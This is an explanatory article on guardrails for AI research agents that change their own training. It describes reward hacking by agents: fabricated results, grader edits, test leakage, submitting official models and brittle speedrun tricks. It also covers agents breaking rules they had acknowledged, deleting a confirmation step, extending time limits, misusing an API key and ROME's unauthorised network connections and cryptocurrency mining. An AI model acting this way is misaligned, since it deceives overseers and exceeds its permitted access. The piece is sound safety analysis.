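# Guardrails for AI Research Agents That Modify Their Own Training

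## How AI agents run research that changes their own training

A research agent is an AI model that plans, codes, runs and interprets experiments with little human input. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The agent has tools for editing files, starting programs and reading their output. AI companies now give these agents a large share of the work of building AI, including writing code that trains new models, generating training data, running experiments and proposing what to try next. The agents sometimes modify the software they run on or the model that will replace them.

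Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its abilities and habits. Developers first train a raw model to predict huge amounts of text, then use post-training to turn it into a usable and safe assistant. An agent with access to the training code or data can affect both stages, including the post-training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. This is why there is interest in guardrails, meaning any technical, human or legal limit on what a research agent may do or change.

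### One loop, step by step

Agents do this work in a loop. They propose a change, run it, score the result, keep or discard the change, and start again. A small and much-copied example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published as open-source code in March 2026. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains the whole training program for a small language model, and the agent may edit any part of it. The third contains the human's plain-English instructions to the agent about what to explore.

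The teaching site Data Science Dojo breaks the loop into five steps. The agent reads the instructions and the training file, which at 630 lines is short enough for a model to take in at once. It forms a hypothesis and edits the file to test it. It starts a five-minute training run. It reads the score and peak memory use from the log. If the score has improved, the agent saves the new version and builds on it, and if not, it goes back to the old one.

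The score is "validation bits per byte", a measure of how well the newly trained model predicts text kept out of its training. If the model gives that text a probability P, and the text is B bytes long, the score is −log₂(P) / B, and lower is better. The formula divides by bytes because the agent may change how the model splits text into units. That would change a per-unit score even if the model predicted no better, but the number of bytes doesn't change.

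The fixed five-minute training time keeps experiments comparable, but it also favors changes that let the model take more training steps in that time. The loop does not test whether those changes would still help in a training run of several weeks. The agent also selects changes using the same validation text hundreds of times, so some of the gain may be specific to that text.

Karpathy's own run completed about 700 experiments in 48 hours, according to a developer writing for the technical publisher O'Reilly. At five minutes each, 700 full runs would take 58 hours back to back, so some presumably crashed early or ran in parallel. Twenty experiments produced genuine improvements, which together made already well-tuned code 11% faster. That success rate of under 3% would discourage a human researcher, but it matters little when an agent can keep running experiments overnight. Tobi Lütke of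 Shopify applied the same pattern to the company's templating software and got 53% faster rendering. A team at SkyPilot used it to run 910 experiments on 16 graphics processors.

The developer's own overnight run had more modest results. Of 40 experiments, the agent kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. It improved the validation score by 5.9% and cut memory use from 44 to 17 gigabytes. Its best change was to halve the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its weights, which fitted more adjustments into the five minutes. Then progress stopped. The developer went through the logs and traced the problem to a linter, a program that tidies code, which had been lowering one training setting from 0.5 to 0.3 at each save. The agent compared saved versions but never checked what was running, so for about four hours it went on proposing ideas and logging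 plausible numbers with a setting it had not chosen. The fault went unnoticed because the loop had no step that would have caught it, not because of any misconduct.

### What the agent can change, and whether it is the agent's "self"

An agent's scaffold is the easiest thing for it to alter. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model, all of which can change without retraining. Such changes are common and don't require a laboratory. The same developer had a batch of agents rewrite 15 prompt templates for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Within an hour the agents had improved 13 of them, but three of those 13 had also got worse in ways that only a manual check revealed.

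Changes to training code are now just as common, as autoresearch shows, and so is training data that a model writes for itself or another model to learn from. Agents normally change weights indirectly, by launching a training run on another model. Researchers do study self-training, in which a model learns from its own output, but agents rarely retrain themselves partway through a project and continue as the new version. None of the laboratory projects described below works that way.

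The scorer is the program, test or model that grades the agent's result. Designers have good reason to lock it, since an agent that can edit its own grades can score well without doing the research. The lock is often incomplete because the scorer is often itself an AI model. Agents now build parts of a successor model, the next model in the line, but no laboratory has reported an agent that designed and trained its own successor from beginning to end.

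That last possibility is what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that is in turn better at building AI, with little or no human involvement. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. People now use the term loosely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) reserves it for full automation, with no human intervention needed, and calls the growing delegation of research work "AI R&D automation". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has defined it more broadly as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", a phrase from a September essay quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Recursive self-improvement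 is already happening by Amodei's definition, but not by the institute's.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. The question applies to autoresearch, where the agent is a commercial model such as Claude and improves a small language model that it will never run on. The agent's own weights stay the same, even after 700 experiments.

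More fundamentally, Salvaggio also objects that each loop depends on an automatic signal to replace human judgment, and a signal that works for one task, such as checking whether code runs faster, may be useless for another, such as deciding whether a question is worth asking. Many copies of one model also tend to converge on the same ideas, but continued improvement would need variety. Salvaggio's best evidence is a study from the summer of 2026, in which agents tackled the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering well enough, but they did not take in feedback, and they did not start over when an approach had plainly failed.

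*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field from September, takes a more measured version of the same view. It counts self-improvement as recursive only if the system gets better at producing the next improvement, so repeated optimisation alone is not enough. The survey finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve the way they make later ones, but it finds no proof yet of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

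Self-improvement can also happen across a whole company rather than within a single program. If Claude speeds up the people who build the next Claude, and the next Claude speeds them up more, then the company is improving its own ability to improve. There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether this is happening at AI laboratories.

### How far the laboratories have gone

Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about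 four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it was weak evidence, partly because METR's own research shows how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Timed experiments provide stronger evidence. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster while producing the same result. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task is a small-scale version of autoresearch with the goal and correctness checks fixed in advance, and on tasks of this kind the models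 perform much better than people.

There is less evidence on how well models choose a research direction. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestions were judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked only moments where the researcher had gone wrong, the 64% figure does not mean that Claude has better judgment than the staff. The increase is more informative, but it also depends on one Claude model's judgment of another.

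Anthropic's most ambitious test gave agents a whole project. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision: can a weaker model reliably train a stronger one? It matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The project had a natural scale. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and the score was the share of the gap recovered:

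(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, recovered 97%. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing.

This result is remarkable, but it has some large qualifications. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as long. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys, as one would expect if part of the 97% came from the test set-up rather than the problem. Together with the failures that Salvaggio reports, the result suggests that agents can design their own experiments when they have a score to measure their progress, but flounder when they have to work out for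 themselves what would count as success.

OpenAI's main example came a month later and is closer to production training. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* that a researcher gave Sol, the company's new flagship, a loosely worded prompt to find the right training configuration, choose the processors, launch the post-training of a smaller model and check that it was running properly. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, then clarified that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training and only had to be adapted. He still estimated that the job would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. So an agent did run post-training, the stage that makes a model safe and usable, but it worked from a largely existing configuration and trained a smaller model in its own family rather than its successor. Sol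 also scored 16.2 points above the previous model, GPT-5.5, on OpenAI's internal index of AI research tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

The best attempt so far to estimate how this work affects the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and were confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and they reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. But Chan and Huamani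 note that METR understood AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

The "about twice" estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with released models alone, one could still argue for a single jump and an otherwise steady pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody else can check the reasoning in full.

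The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public statements did not match its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

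Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for overall progress to double, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) In this model, capability is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Better methods require both labour and computing for experiments, and if these matter equally, output rises with the square root of each. With no extra computing, methods that improve two to three times as fast therefore need four to nine times the labour. Cotra arrives at about ten times after accounting for each new idea being harder to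 find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR itself doubts what staff say in surveys. The squaring also makes the answer very sensitive to its starting point. Starting from 1.4 instead of two lowers the required speedup, before the allowance for harder ideas, from as much as nine to about three, which would still be a large change in how fast a laboratory can work.

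### What a guardrail costs

An agent limited to a list of approved steps would not have come up with halving the batch size. Research agents are useful because they are free to try things. The same freedom lets an agent tamper with the scorer instead of improving the model, use computers or passwords that nobody gave it, or weaken a model's safety training over many rounds of changes. Better models do not necessarily overstep less often. OpenAI reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

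Guardrails reduce these dangers, but they also reduce the speed, quality or range of the agent's useful research. In principle, researchers can measure this capability loss by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the guardrail and comparing the results. However, the unguarded score may be partly fake. Suppose an agent scores 80 without a guardrail and 70 with it, and six of those ten points came from tampering with the scorer. Then only four points of real research were lost. Telling the four points from the six requires a held-out test, made of material the agent never sees.

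Guardrails vary widely in how much they restrict or slow research. In autoresearch, the agent may not edit the evaluation, bring in different data or install new software packages. The ban on editing the evaluation probably hinders an honest agent very little. The other two bans rule out whole families of ideas, and it is an open question how many of those ideas are good. A guardrail can also save time. The developer who lost four hours to the linter estimated that three lines of code, checking before each experiment that the file was intact, would have saved that time and given a better final result. Human review is among the guardrails that slow research most, because people read code more slowly than agents write it, and Anthropic warns that it could become the bottleneck in AI development.

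Agents can change some of their own guardrails. One of the agents that rewrote prompt templates for the O'Reilly developer found a step that paused to ask the user a question. Nobody had written down the reason for the step, and the agent deleted it as unnecessary friction.

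## How agents raise their score without doing the research

Reward hacking means raising a score by subverting the measurement instead of doing the task. For example, a research agent might train a model on the test questions. An agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because a research loop keeps whatever scores well, including changes that score well only because of a flaw in the scorer.

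### Why a loop collects flaws in its scorer

Suppose 3% of an agent's experiments are real improvements, about the rate in Karpathy's autoresearch run, and another 1% raise the score through a flaw in the scorer. The loop discards the other 96%, so a quarter of the changes it keeps are fake. If the easy improvements run out and the real rate drops to 0.5%, while flaws stay as easy to find, two-thirds of the kept changes are fake. In general, if p is the share of experiments that yield real gains and q is the share that yield fake ones, the fake share of kept changes is q / (p + q). This share rises over a long run unless flaws get harder to find as quickly as improvements do.

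Fake gains can also be larger than real ones. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta's AI research lab, describes an agent whose task was to make a language model produce text faster. The agent returned dummy text during the speed test, which raised the measured speed by 47%, from 844 to 1,238 tokens (word fragments) per second. Legitimate improvements to well-tuned code are rarely close to that large.

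Agents can read the evaluation code, or work out roughly what it does, and shape their solutions to exploit flaws that a blind search would find only by accident. They can do this even when the final scoring uses hidden data on a separate machine. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) trace the problem to relying on a single test score, which an agent can raise by tampering with the evaluator or letting test data leak into training.

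The goal itself can also be flawed. Li and colleagues had an agent write tests for AI models and counted a test as better if the models scored lower on it. An agent can easily meet that goal by writing impossible tests, so the researchers had an AI model check each version for feasibility and other qualities. In one run, the fifth version was the hardest so far (models scored 47.4 out of 100 on it), but it failed the feasibility check. A loop that used only scores would have built on that version. This one went back to the third version, and by the eighth it had a valid test that was even harder, with a score of 43.5.

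### Eight kinds of hack

Li and colleagues sorted the hacks they saw in research agents' records into eight kinds and used these to build HackBench, a set of 169 records that tests whether AI monitors can find the hack. Even the best monitors miss many of the hacks.

| Kind | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Makes up or duplicates results | Writes fake result files that show a perfect score on a search task |
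| Grader hijack | Changes the scoring code or something it depends on | Edits the grader to count the best of several runs instead of their average |
| Label leakage | Uses test data to train, choose or predict | Adds the test set to the training data and repeats it up to ten times |
| Omission | Leaves bad results out of the report | Reports the best saved version of a model when the task requires the final one |
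| Synthetic substitution | Swaps the intended data, model or test for an easier one | Replaces the required evaluation model with a smaller one |
| Skipping the work | Submits something trivial or recycled | Presents stored predictions from earlier methods as a new method |
| Overfitting | Exploits known features of the test data | Forces its predictions to match the test's equal numbers of each answer |
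| Measurement exploit | Exploits what the scoring function measures | Returns dummy text during a speed test |

Locking the scoring code, as autoresearch does, blocks grader hijacks and some substitutions. Most other hacks work without changing the scorer. The score doesn't reveal them, so someone has to check how the agent got it. That takes some knowledge of the task, because using a ready-made model or cutting computation can be legitimate if the agent still does the real work. The reviewer also has a lot to read, since the median HackBench record contains 264 commands and the median number of hacking commands is one.

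HackBench does not show how common each kind of hack is, because agents came up with the hacks in only 41 of its 169 records. The researchers had another AI model insert hacks into the remaining 128, since natural ones were too rare and too similar to one another.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on how often agents cheat on real AI development work. It has agents post-train a small language model. In each run, the agent has ten hours on a single H100, a graphics processor that AI companies use for training, to raise a raw model's score on one benchmark. The agent has internet access but gets no starter code or training data. Four raw models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) are each paired with seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, software tools, creative writing and medical advice. The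 leading agents tried each of the 28 combinations three times, for a total of 84 runs per agent.

The rules forbid training on the benchmark's test questions or answers, changing the evaluation script, and training or submitting any model other than the assigned one. After each run, an AI judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex checks the agent's code for test data and forbidden models. If the judge flags a run, it gets the score the assigned model had before the agent trained it.

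The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of each benchmark is proportional to

1 / (official score − raw score)

where the official score is that of the version that the model's own developer post-trained. A point therefore counts for more on benchmarks where the developers gained little. A point on AIME, a mathematics competition, counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly.

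Raw models score 7.5% on this scale, and the official versions score 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9% as an agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 led the first published results in March 2026 with 23.2%. Some of this early progress came only from better formatting. The raw models scored 18.1% without any training when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, because the examples showed them how to lay out an answer.

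Clark reports in *Import AI 468*, an AI research newsletter, that the best score had reached 44.7% by August. It came from Locus, a research scaffold that the startup Intology built around Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 34.1% without Locus, and Claude Fable 5 scored 41.8%. Intology says that the benchmark's creators verified its results and checked them for cheating. In a variant without the ten-hour limit, Locus used more than 4,000 H100 hours and scored 51.6%, beating the human baseline.

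Rank and colleagues found 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had 12 flags in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

Some agents cheated openly. MiniMax M2.5 trained ten times on all 448 questions of a science benchmark and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of a model as its own work and explained why in a note in its code. But in one case Opus 4.6 made superficial changes to copied problems, apparently to hide their source.

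Other cases are harder to judge. Opus 4.6 looked at which questions its model got wrong and generated training data to target those failures. Teachers do much the same with past exam papers, and the rules allowed agents to view the questions. The judge is instructed to treat unclear overlap with test data as a violation. The researchers accept that it may have flagged some honest runs and missed some dishonest ones.

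Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags were on the coding benchmark HumanEval, which accounted for 12 of its 84 runs. If each flag was for a separate run, Opus 4.6 broke the rules in two-thirds of its HumanEval runs and in about one in 18 of the others. This may be partly because HumanEval problems are easy to find online. In one case the agent used a public coding dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, which could easily happen by accident.

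GPT-5.1 Codex Max probably made an honest mistake. The public BFCL dataset has a section labelled "train" that contains the evaluation questions, and the agent trained on it while working with three of the four raw models. The same agent produced one of the study's most impressive results, a score of 89% on BFCL with a model whose official version scores 67%. The judge must have cleared that run, since a flag would have cut its score to the raw model's, but I would still want a second check on the result.

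The PostTrainBench team has since re-audited its leaderboard. Li and colleagues say it did so after agents built training data around test items, trained on the output of outside models, and submitted official versions of models instead of the raw ones they were assigned.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Agents can also produce misleading gains without breaking any explicit rule. METR (2026) studied this using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six AI models try to beat a record of about 86 seconds, and spent up to $10,000 on a single run.

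GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran their final versions again. Training times vary from run to run, and the loop had kept versions that happened to run fast. This problem gets worse as an agent tries more variants, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650. If 650 equally good variants had scores that varied independently along a bell curve, the best would score about three standard deviations above the average by chance. METR dealt with this by running each apparent improvement at least 40 more times, which takes more computing time but doesn't restrict the agent's research.

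After these checks, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The contest's maintainer then reviewed the changes and rejected several as brittle. One stopped training the first time the model reached the target accuracy. Another froze part of the network once the model was very close to the target. These changes save time only because the agent knows the exact target. METR calls this a special case of reward hacking, though the maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable. The maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's were worth keeping, which leaves gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%.

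In earlier versions of the task, the agents had tried to cheat more directly. METR then moved the timer and the accuracy check into files that the agent could not edit, added a check that the model was untrained at the start, and had the protected code calculate the score from the model's raw predictions. METR believes these changes barely affect how its results should be interpreted. It did not compare the same agents with and without the changes, so it is unknown how much they reduce the agents' capability, though the reduction is probably small, as with autoresearch's locked evaluation.

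An agent can inflate its score without breaking any rules. When METR started agents from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 began applying improvements that people had made later and that it already knew from its training. A score based on remembered answers doesn't show how well the agent can discover new ones, and METR left these runs out of its main results.

### Do more capable agents cheat more?

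Rank and colleagues argue that more capable agents are better at finding paths they can exploit. Their best agent also had the most flags.

Their own data only weakly support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags, though it scored 21.6%, close enough to Opus 4.6's 23.2% that the difference may be chance. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored around 10%, and both cheated. Those two agents had only 28 runs each, compared with 84 for Opus 4.6, so raw flag counts make Opus look worse than they should.

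In a newer and wider comparison, by contrast, the strongest models cheated least, which suggests that capability alone does not drive cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several open-weight models, which anyone can download, were also among those that cheated most.

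The scenarios, however, are ordinary jobs for a software agent, not research tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which the agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report. Gray Swan counts this as cheating, along with tampering with a scorer and crossing a forbidden boundary. PostTrainBench's judge looks only for test data and forbidden models when agents train small models, and METR's study covers a single speed contest, so the cheating rate in one of these is weak evidence of the rate in another.

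The same model can behave very differently on different tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a set of programming tasks called MirrorCode. Opus 4.6's rate on PostTrainBench was about 14%. The two figures count different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the task matters a great deal.

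Newer models do not always cheat more than older ones. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, an older set of tests, found that Claude 3.7 hacked more than both its predecessor, Claude 3.5, and the later Opus 4. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most. The results also shifted with small changes in the wording of the prompt. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found that at least one, a Claude model, never took them.

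I think the most likely explanation is that capability gives an agent more ways to cheat, while its training and the task largely determine whether it does. Even a low rate of cheating is a concern, because a more capable model can find cheats that are harder to detect and do more damage. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the UK AI Security Institute's warning that the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate stays constant.

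### How agents pick up cheating

Training can teach a model to cheat. AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers have to design these tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that score well. This is the same selection problem as in a research loop, except that the result ends up in the model's weights. Each problem can also worsen the other. Li and colleagues point out that the programs that score research agents are the kind that supply rewards in training, so an unnoticed hack can shape the next model.

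A model that is trained to cheat can learn more than the particular trick that worked, which makes the cheating more worrying. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tests this with 8,993 tasks written by AI models. The researchers trained models on examples of cheating that did little harm, and the models went on to cheat on higher-stakes tasks that were not in the training. This is causal evidence, because the researchers introduced the cheating themselves. But they did so by showing the models examples, and a model that discovers a cheat by trial and error may learn something different from it. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August that is closer to that situation. In that study, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

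Agents can also learn to cheat from one another, with no change to their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, including many that rarely did so when working alone.

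The cheating also continued after the task changed. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. These results come from different experiments, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the reviewer helped. The copying matters for research loops, which usually keep a log of failed experiments so that the agent won't repeat them. Other agents can learn a cheat that stays in the log. Deleting it could prevent this, but would also remove a record that people might need to understand what went wrong.

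### Telling the agent not to cheat

The simplest guardrail is to explicitly prohibit reward hacking in the agent's instructions. In preliminary experiments by Li and colleagues, agents with this instruction rarely hacked, and the hacks that remained were of only a few types, such as making up results or picking the luckiest of several runs. Li and colleagues therefore had to insert most of HackBench's hacks artificially.

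PostTrainBench's agents also had written rules, which they plainly understood. Claude noted that it could not use test data for training, and OpenAI's models reminded themselves to avoid leaks. In one run, Claude was considering the official version of a model, reread the instructions and went back to the raw one. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 was flagged 12 times, and another agent restated a restriction on using an API key, then violated that restriction hours later.

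The two results may be closer than they look, because Li and colleagues give no figure for "rarely" and most PostTrainBench runs were clean too. Some of the flags, such as those for the mislabelled BFCL data, may reflect unintentional violations, which a prohibition cannot prevent.

The choice of models probably explains part of what remains. Li and colleagues generated their research records with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. In PostTrainBench, most of the documented violations came from other companies' models, while GPT-5.3 Codex had only one substantive flag. But OpenAI's models also differ in how well they follow instructions, since the older o3 often hacked even when told not to.

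Agents may also break rules that have dropped out of their context. When a run exceeds the amount of text a model can hold at once, the scaffold summarises earlier material, and the summary may omit a rule. Rank and colleagues suspect this happened in the API key case. If so, an easy fix is for the scaffold to repeat the rules at intervals. But HackBench's runs were also long, with a median of more than a million characters, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

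Agents also break rules they remember. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted as cheating any action in its cybersecurity tests that was outside the permitted scope or against an explicit rule, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

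I suspect agents break the rules more because their honest attempts fail than because they forget the rules. Kimi K2.5 swapped in the official model after its own training attempts produced garbage, and the API key violation also followed hours of failed training. An agent told to get the highest possible score and never ask for help has no good option once the honest approach stops working. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. One could give the same agents the same rules on easy and hard versions of a task, and see whether permission to report failure reduces cheating.

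The wording may matter as well. A general ban on reward hacking covers tricks nobody has thought of, but leaves the agent to decide what counts. A list of specific rules is clearer but has gaps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) can be used to compare the two approaches. It plants detectable hacks in programming tasks and varies how much the prompt tells the agent about them, so the tests include hacks the prompt does not anticipate.

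Prohibiting a method takes almost no computing power, but it can narrow the research. PostTrainBench's restrictions on outside models rule out some forms of distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's output. Rank and colleagues list distillation among the methods that agents would probably need to match the official models. A vaguer ban could have a wider effect. An agent that interprets a warning against overfitting strictly might avoid freezing part of a network late in training, even though the NanoGPT maintainer considers this a reasonable technique when it isn't tied to the exact target. Neither HackBench nor PostTrainBench measured how much honest progress agents lose to such bans.

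## Compute, credentials and network access taken without permission

An agent can also raise its score by doing real research with resources it was not given. Extra computing time helps with most projects. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit in PostTrainBench, agents given one hour scored about 10–12%. With the full ten hours, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% and GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 19.7%.

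Suppose an agent that uses c hours of computing gets a score of g(c). If its reward is also g(c), it gains by using more computing for as long as the score keeps rising. Developers could instead set the reward to g(c) − λc, where λ is a penalty for each hour. The agent then does best to stop when another hour would add less than λ to the score. But the penalty also discourages long experiments that might have produced useful results, and it applies only to hours that somebody measures.

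This incentive could lead an agent to exceed a budget, use a credential (a password or access key) for a forbidden purpose, or act outside its sandbox, the isolated computing environment it is supposed to work in. An agent could do any of these without wanting power or independence. The incentive does not explain every case, and it is a poor explanation for the most famous one.

### Time limits and access keys

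An early example is AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI and academic partners built in 2024 to write whole research papers. Its developers limited each experiment to two hours. When an experiment ran over, the agent sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run it kept relaunching its own program until a person stepped in, and in another it saved the model so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

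The developers described this as bypassing their constraints, but The Stack's *AI Scientist LLM goes rogue* quotes the lead author, Chris Lu, as saying that the prompts never mentioned the time limit. An agent whose job includes fixing failed experiments may well treat an unexplained cut-off as another fault. The developers could easily have mentioned the limit. They had also used very little sandboxing, and they recommended isolated containers, storage limits and restricted internet access for such systems.

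In PostTrainBench, an agent broke a rule that it had seen. The agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, was training a small model for creative writing. An OpenAI model grades the creative writing test, so the agent had a working key to OpenAI's paid service and an instruction to use it only for scoring. About two and a half hours in, the agent noted that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data, and switched to public datasets. Several training attempts then produced garbled text. At about hour seven, the agent used the key to generate a few hundred writing examples with another OpenAI model. It did not mention the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

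The researchers found only one such case, and they say the written rule made the practice much less common. But a technical limit would not have depended on the agent remembering the rule after hours of failed experiments. The agent got its data from GPT-4o mini, while the grader was GPT-5-mini, so a key that worked only with the grader would have blocked the request. The agent could still have asked the grader for examples, however. A safer design keeps the key on a separate server, which receives the trained model's answers and returns a score. An agent that followed the rules would lose very little, since they already banned using the key to get data.

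### ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to Alibaba, describes ROME, an open-source agent based on the Qwen3 family of models. While the team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, with the agent running code in sandboxes, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

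The team first treated the violations as an ordinary security incident, perhaps caused by a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But they recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the team compared the alert times with its training records, the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions involved. It had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address and used training processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in any prompt or needed for the tasks.

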